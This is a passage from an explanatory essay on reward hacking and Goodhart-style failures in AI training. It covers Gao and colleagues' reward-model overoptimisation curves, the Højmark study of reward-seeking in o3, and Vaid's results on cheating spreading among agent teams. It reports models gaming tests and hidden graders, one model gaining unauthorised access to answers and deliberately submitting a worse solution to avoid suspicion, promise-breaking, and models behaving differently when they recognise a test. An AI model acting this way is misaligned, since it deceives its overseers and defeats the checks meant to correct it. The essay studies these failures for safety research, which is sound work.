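After a genuine high reading, the chance of sun is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, so going out without a coat earns 5.12 on average. After the dog has pressed the button, the chance of sun is 50% and the average is 0. We can use these figures to calculate what each strategy is worth.

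| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Wait for a genuine high reading, then go out without a coat | 4.12 |
| Go out at once, with a coat if the reading is low | 3.48 |
| Press the button if the reading is low, then go out without a coat | 2.06 |

Ashton trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and DQN, ten times each. A2C learned to wait in all ten runs and earned an average of 4.15, while DQN learned to press the button in all ten and earned 2.05. When the dog could see the pressure, neither algorithm pressed the button.

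Ashton suggests that this happens because DQN learns from a memory of past experiences that doesn't record whether the dog had just pressed the button. DQN therefore can't tell genuine high readings from faked ones, and the good walks that followed genuine readings make the faked ones seem valuable. DQN also learns about strategies other than the one it is following, which mixes the two kinds of reading further. A2C learns only from its current strategy, so a dog that keeps pressing the button soon experiences the disappointing results. Ashton had not tested this explanation and was surprised that A2C succeeded.

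This is causal failure by metric manipulation, and the AI system misleads only itself. The result shows that such failures can occur in AI, but A2C's success somewhat supports Garrabrant's view that they are easy to avoid. Both algorithms used tiny networks with default settings, so the result is mainly of historical interest. The failure was also easy to notice, because pressing the button lowered the dog's reward. By contrast, a system that hacks its reward gets a higher score, so the developer gets no warning from it.

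### Too much optimisation of a flawed score

The case for extremal failure rests on how strongly AI training can optimize. In one of Garrabrant's examples, which resembles the factory that pushed x to its limit and was left with no y, M and G are positively correlated, but M² + G² has an upper limit. Searching through more candidates improves both M and G at first, but a long enough search ends with M close to its maximum and G close to 0.

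Gao and colleagues measured this effect in chatbots in 2022. Companies cannot ask people to judge every answer, so they train a *reward model*, a program that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer, and then train the chatbot to score well on it. Collecting enough human judgements for the study would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people. This let them calculate the "true" score of any answer. The large model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these comparisons to train smaller reward models, which served as the proxies.

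They then optimised against each proxy in two ways. *Best-of-n* generates n answers and picks the one with the highest proxy score. Reinforcement learning changes the chatbot itself. In both cases the true score at first rose and later fell, following simple formulas:

best-of-n: true score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: true score = d(α − β log d)

Here d measures how far the answers have moved from those of the original chatbot. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. α determines how fast the true score rises at first, and β determines how quickly further optimisation reduces the gain.

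For best-of-n, d² = log n − (n − 1)/n. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the answer chosen from 10 has an average true score of 0.90. The average peaks at 1.25 with about 1,400 answers and drops to 1.16 with 60,000. These values of α and β are invented, but measured scores follow a curve of the same shape. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed its predictions for up to 60,000.

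Gao and colleagues also matched their results to Manheim and Garrabrant's four failures. They attribute part of α to regressional failure, because optimisation partly selects for noise and the true score therefore rises more slowly than the proxy. Normally distributed noise could slow this rise but never reverse it, so they attribute the fall in the true score, and therefore β, mainly to extremal failure. As optimisation continues, the answers look less and less like those the reward model learned from. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which they interpret as greater robustness.

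"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treats causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure. Suppose informative answers tend to be both better and longer. A reward model may learn to reward length, and the chatbot then writes longer answers that are no better. This is a fair description of reinforcement learning, which changes how the chatbot writes and so can lead it to add padding. But by Garrabrant's test, best-of-n can't cause this failure, because it only selects among finished answers, and the longest answers in a batch will still tend to be the more informative ones.

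Fresh judgements reduce the extremal part but leave the regressional part unchanged. If a company trains a new reward model k times along the way, each one covers a distance of only d/k. The formula for reinforcement learning then predicts an extra gain of βd log k, if α and β stay the same and the distances add up. With β at 0.2, d at 5 and k at 4, the gain is about 1.4.

The set-up also leaves out the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mentioned a robot hand that learned from human feedback to place itself so that it only appeared to grasp a ball. They also did not expect adversarial failure, because the models of the time were not powerful enough to manipulate a reward model deliberately. They warned that their formulas might no longer hold once models could do so.

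### Models that follow the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) collects several cases of models cheating on tasks. The independent evaluator METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. Anthropic reported that its Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

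Such cases don't show how much a model generally depends on the grader. A model that tries to do what its developer wants and a *reward-seeker*, which does whatever it believes the grader rewards, behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developer wants. Højmark and colleagues, who work at the research group Apollo Research and at OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed about the two:

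1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and company memos, describing a world where the grader rewards one thing and another party prefers the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of a model on these documents, and a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared how often each followed the grader.

The second party is necessary because a model that learns only the grader's preferences may assume that users share them, and may follow the grader to please users. Many of the preferences were about trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code.

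To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified whom each model was trained to please, except that the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in one run of reinforcement learning without any safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. This trend was strong on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two. When the documents described a conflict between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the results changed much less across versions.

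In one task involving honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and finishing the job. Some copies had learned that the grader rewards finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and others had learned the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing the job | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
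|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A model that followed the leadership would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version broke fewer promises than the early one when it believed that the grader valued honesty, so it hadn't simply become more dishonest. Its honesty had come to depend much more on what it thought the grader rewarded. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports, gave similar results.

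The method also picked out models that other researchers had trained to hack their rewards. On a choice between two ways of writing code, the ordinary version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, while the version trained to hack shifted by 86. For another model, Kimi K2.5, training to hack raised the average shift from 2 points to 15.

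This is strong evidence about one run of o3, but it may not apply to every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) reports an attempt to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. The effect did not appear. Olmo's training may have differed in some important way, or the original result may be less general than it seems.

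In the taxonomy, the broken promises look like a cobra effect, with the developer's reward as the incentive. This classification is disputable because adversarial failure requires an agent with a different goal. Højmark and colleagues define a reward-seeker by how it responds to beliefs about the grader. Their definition covers both a model that seeks approval for its own sake and one that uses approval to protect some other aim, and only the second resembles Garrabrant's treacherous system. Someone who prefers not to attribute goals to a model can call the mechanism causal failure, since breaking the promise raises the score in a way that does not serve the developer.

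### Cheating in teams of agents

AI agents increasingly work in teams, where they can see one another's results. Vaid's *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed this test or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

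Among agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents into teams of 4 and 16 with a shared file, which listed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been acceptable. In the first round, 133 of 408 agents (33%) cheated, even though the file was still empty.

The agents couldn't have copied anyone at that point. A further experiment traced the cause to one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. When single agents received this sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 cheated. This is probably the effect Campbell described. The test was just as faulty before, but now the agents knew that someone would use the result to make a decision.

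Several of the taxonomy's labels fit this case. If one of ten tests is faulty, correct code passes nine and only wrong code passes all ten. M and G therefore rise together up to nine passes and diverge at ten, as in an extremal failure. The failure is also adversarial if the agents care more about acceptance than about the user's problem. The instructions had explicitly ruled out passing the tests as the user's goal, which counts against the defense that the sentence about acceptance misled the agents into thinking it was.

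### Is a trained model a strategic agent?

Strategic classification has the most developed theory of how agents respond to a rule, so it would be useful if it applied to AI systems. An AI system that seeks reward partly resembles an applicant, because it tries to please a grader, forms beliefs about what the grader rewards, and changes its behaviour when those beliefs change.

Højmark and colleagues' experiment is a little like the one in Kenya, where researchers varied what an app rewarded and measured how people responded. The researchers in Kenya knew the size of each payment, so they could calculate in money what it cost people to change their behaviour. Nobody knows how strongly a grader's approval influences a model, or how strongly the model resists breaking a promise. Only the ratio of the two is needed to predict a response, but a ratio measured for promises in one coding task may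 be wrong for another kind of cheating, and it can change with further training. For o3, the response to the grader's preference grew from 16 percentage points to 78 during a single run.

A more important difference is that strategic classification takes people's aims as given, whereas training shapes a model's aims. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, describe how this can happen without anyone intending it. They show that the spread of a trait during reinforcement learning follows the Price equation from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, with successful attempts becoming more common in proportion to their reward, this is

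change in average trait = covariance of trait and reward ÷ average reward

Suppose 10% of a model's attempts involve guessing what the grader checks. These attempts succeed 80% of the time and the others 60%, so the average success rate is 62%. After one round of training, the guessing share rises to 0.1 × 80/62, or about 13%. After ten rounds it is about 66%. Soubki and colleagues found that their estimates closely tracked the changes in the language models they trained. They call the process *trait hitchhiking*, because a trait that the reward doesn't target spreads when it is more common in successful attempts.

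None of the failures described so far requires an agent with a strategy. Training selects among a model's attempts by score, much as an authority selects schools by their marks, and whatever tends to accompany a high score becomes more common. But training can also select for a habit of working out what the grader rewards. A model with that habit starts to behave like a strategic agent, so selection can produce the adversary that the taxonomy treats as a separate party.

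Van der Weij and colleagues developed a related framework in Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work in many situations, such as reward-seeking. Suppose a company trains a model on 10,000 tasks, split equally among 10 kinds. A trick that works for only one kind can earn a reward on 1,000 tasks. If there are 100 kinds, the trick can earn a reward on only 100, while guessing what the grader will reward may earn one on all 10,000. The toy model in *Physics of RL* leads to the same hypothesis. In that model, reward-seeking can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the tasks are varied enough.

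If this is right, developers face a trade-off. Training on more varied tasks is a natural remedy for extremal failure, because it leaves fewer situations unlike anything the system has seen, but it would also make reward-seeking, and therefore adversarial failure, more likely.

Strategic classification's remedy could also backfire in AI training. When the authority raised its bar to 7 to account for gaming, qualified applicants had to inflate their scores to get in. This wasted effort but did not change the applicants themselves. A developer who trained a model against such a bar would reward gaming in every round, and would presumably get a model that games more.

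### When the system responds to the test itself

Regressional failure looks like the mildest of the four, at least when errors are independent of the goal and very large errors are rare enough. Extremal failure can do far more damage, but a developer can look for it by comparing the proxy with fresh human judgements, and can stop optimizing before the true score falls. Causal mistakes are harder to find before release. It is unclear how common they are in current AI systems, because the example of Ashton's dog provides little evidence about this.

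Adversarial failure undermines the checks meant to catch it. Højmark and colleagues point out that a reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants gets a high reward, so training has nothing to penalise. Training a model not to misbehave may only teach it what the grader rewards in that situation. Some models also recognise the tests for reward-seeking. When researchers told OpenAI's GPT-5.5 that a grader and users wanted different styles of code, it treated the contrast as a test and wrote what users wanted. This is one reason Højmark and colleagues used training documents to change models' beliefs instead of stating the grader's preference in the task.

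Garrabrant's view that adversarial failure is exceptionally hard to avoid therefore has more support now than it had in 2017. But the reward-seekers that researchers have found need not be the treacherous systems he described. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* compares systems that pursue whatever makes training favour them, such as reward, with *schemers*, which do so only as a means to a long-term goal. Training may favour both because each has one aim that applies in every situation. A schemer must also be able to work out when good behaviour no longer serves its goal and it should stop. If training never uses that reasoning, it may fade, leaving a system that only seeks reward.

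A company that finds a reward-seeker can improve the system's behaviour by improving the grader, as long as the system believes a grader is there. A schemer might behave just as well under the better grader while keeping its long-term goal.
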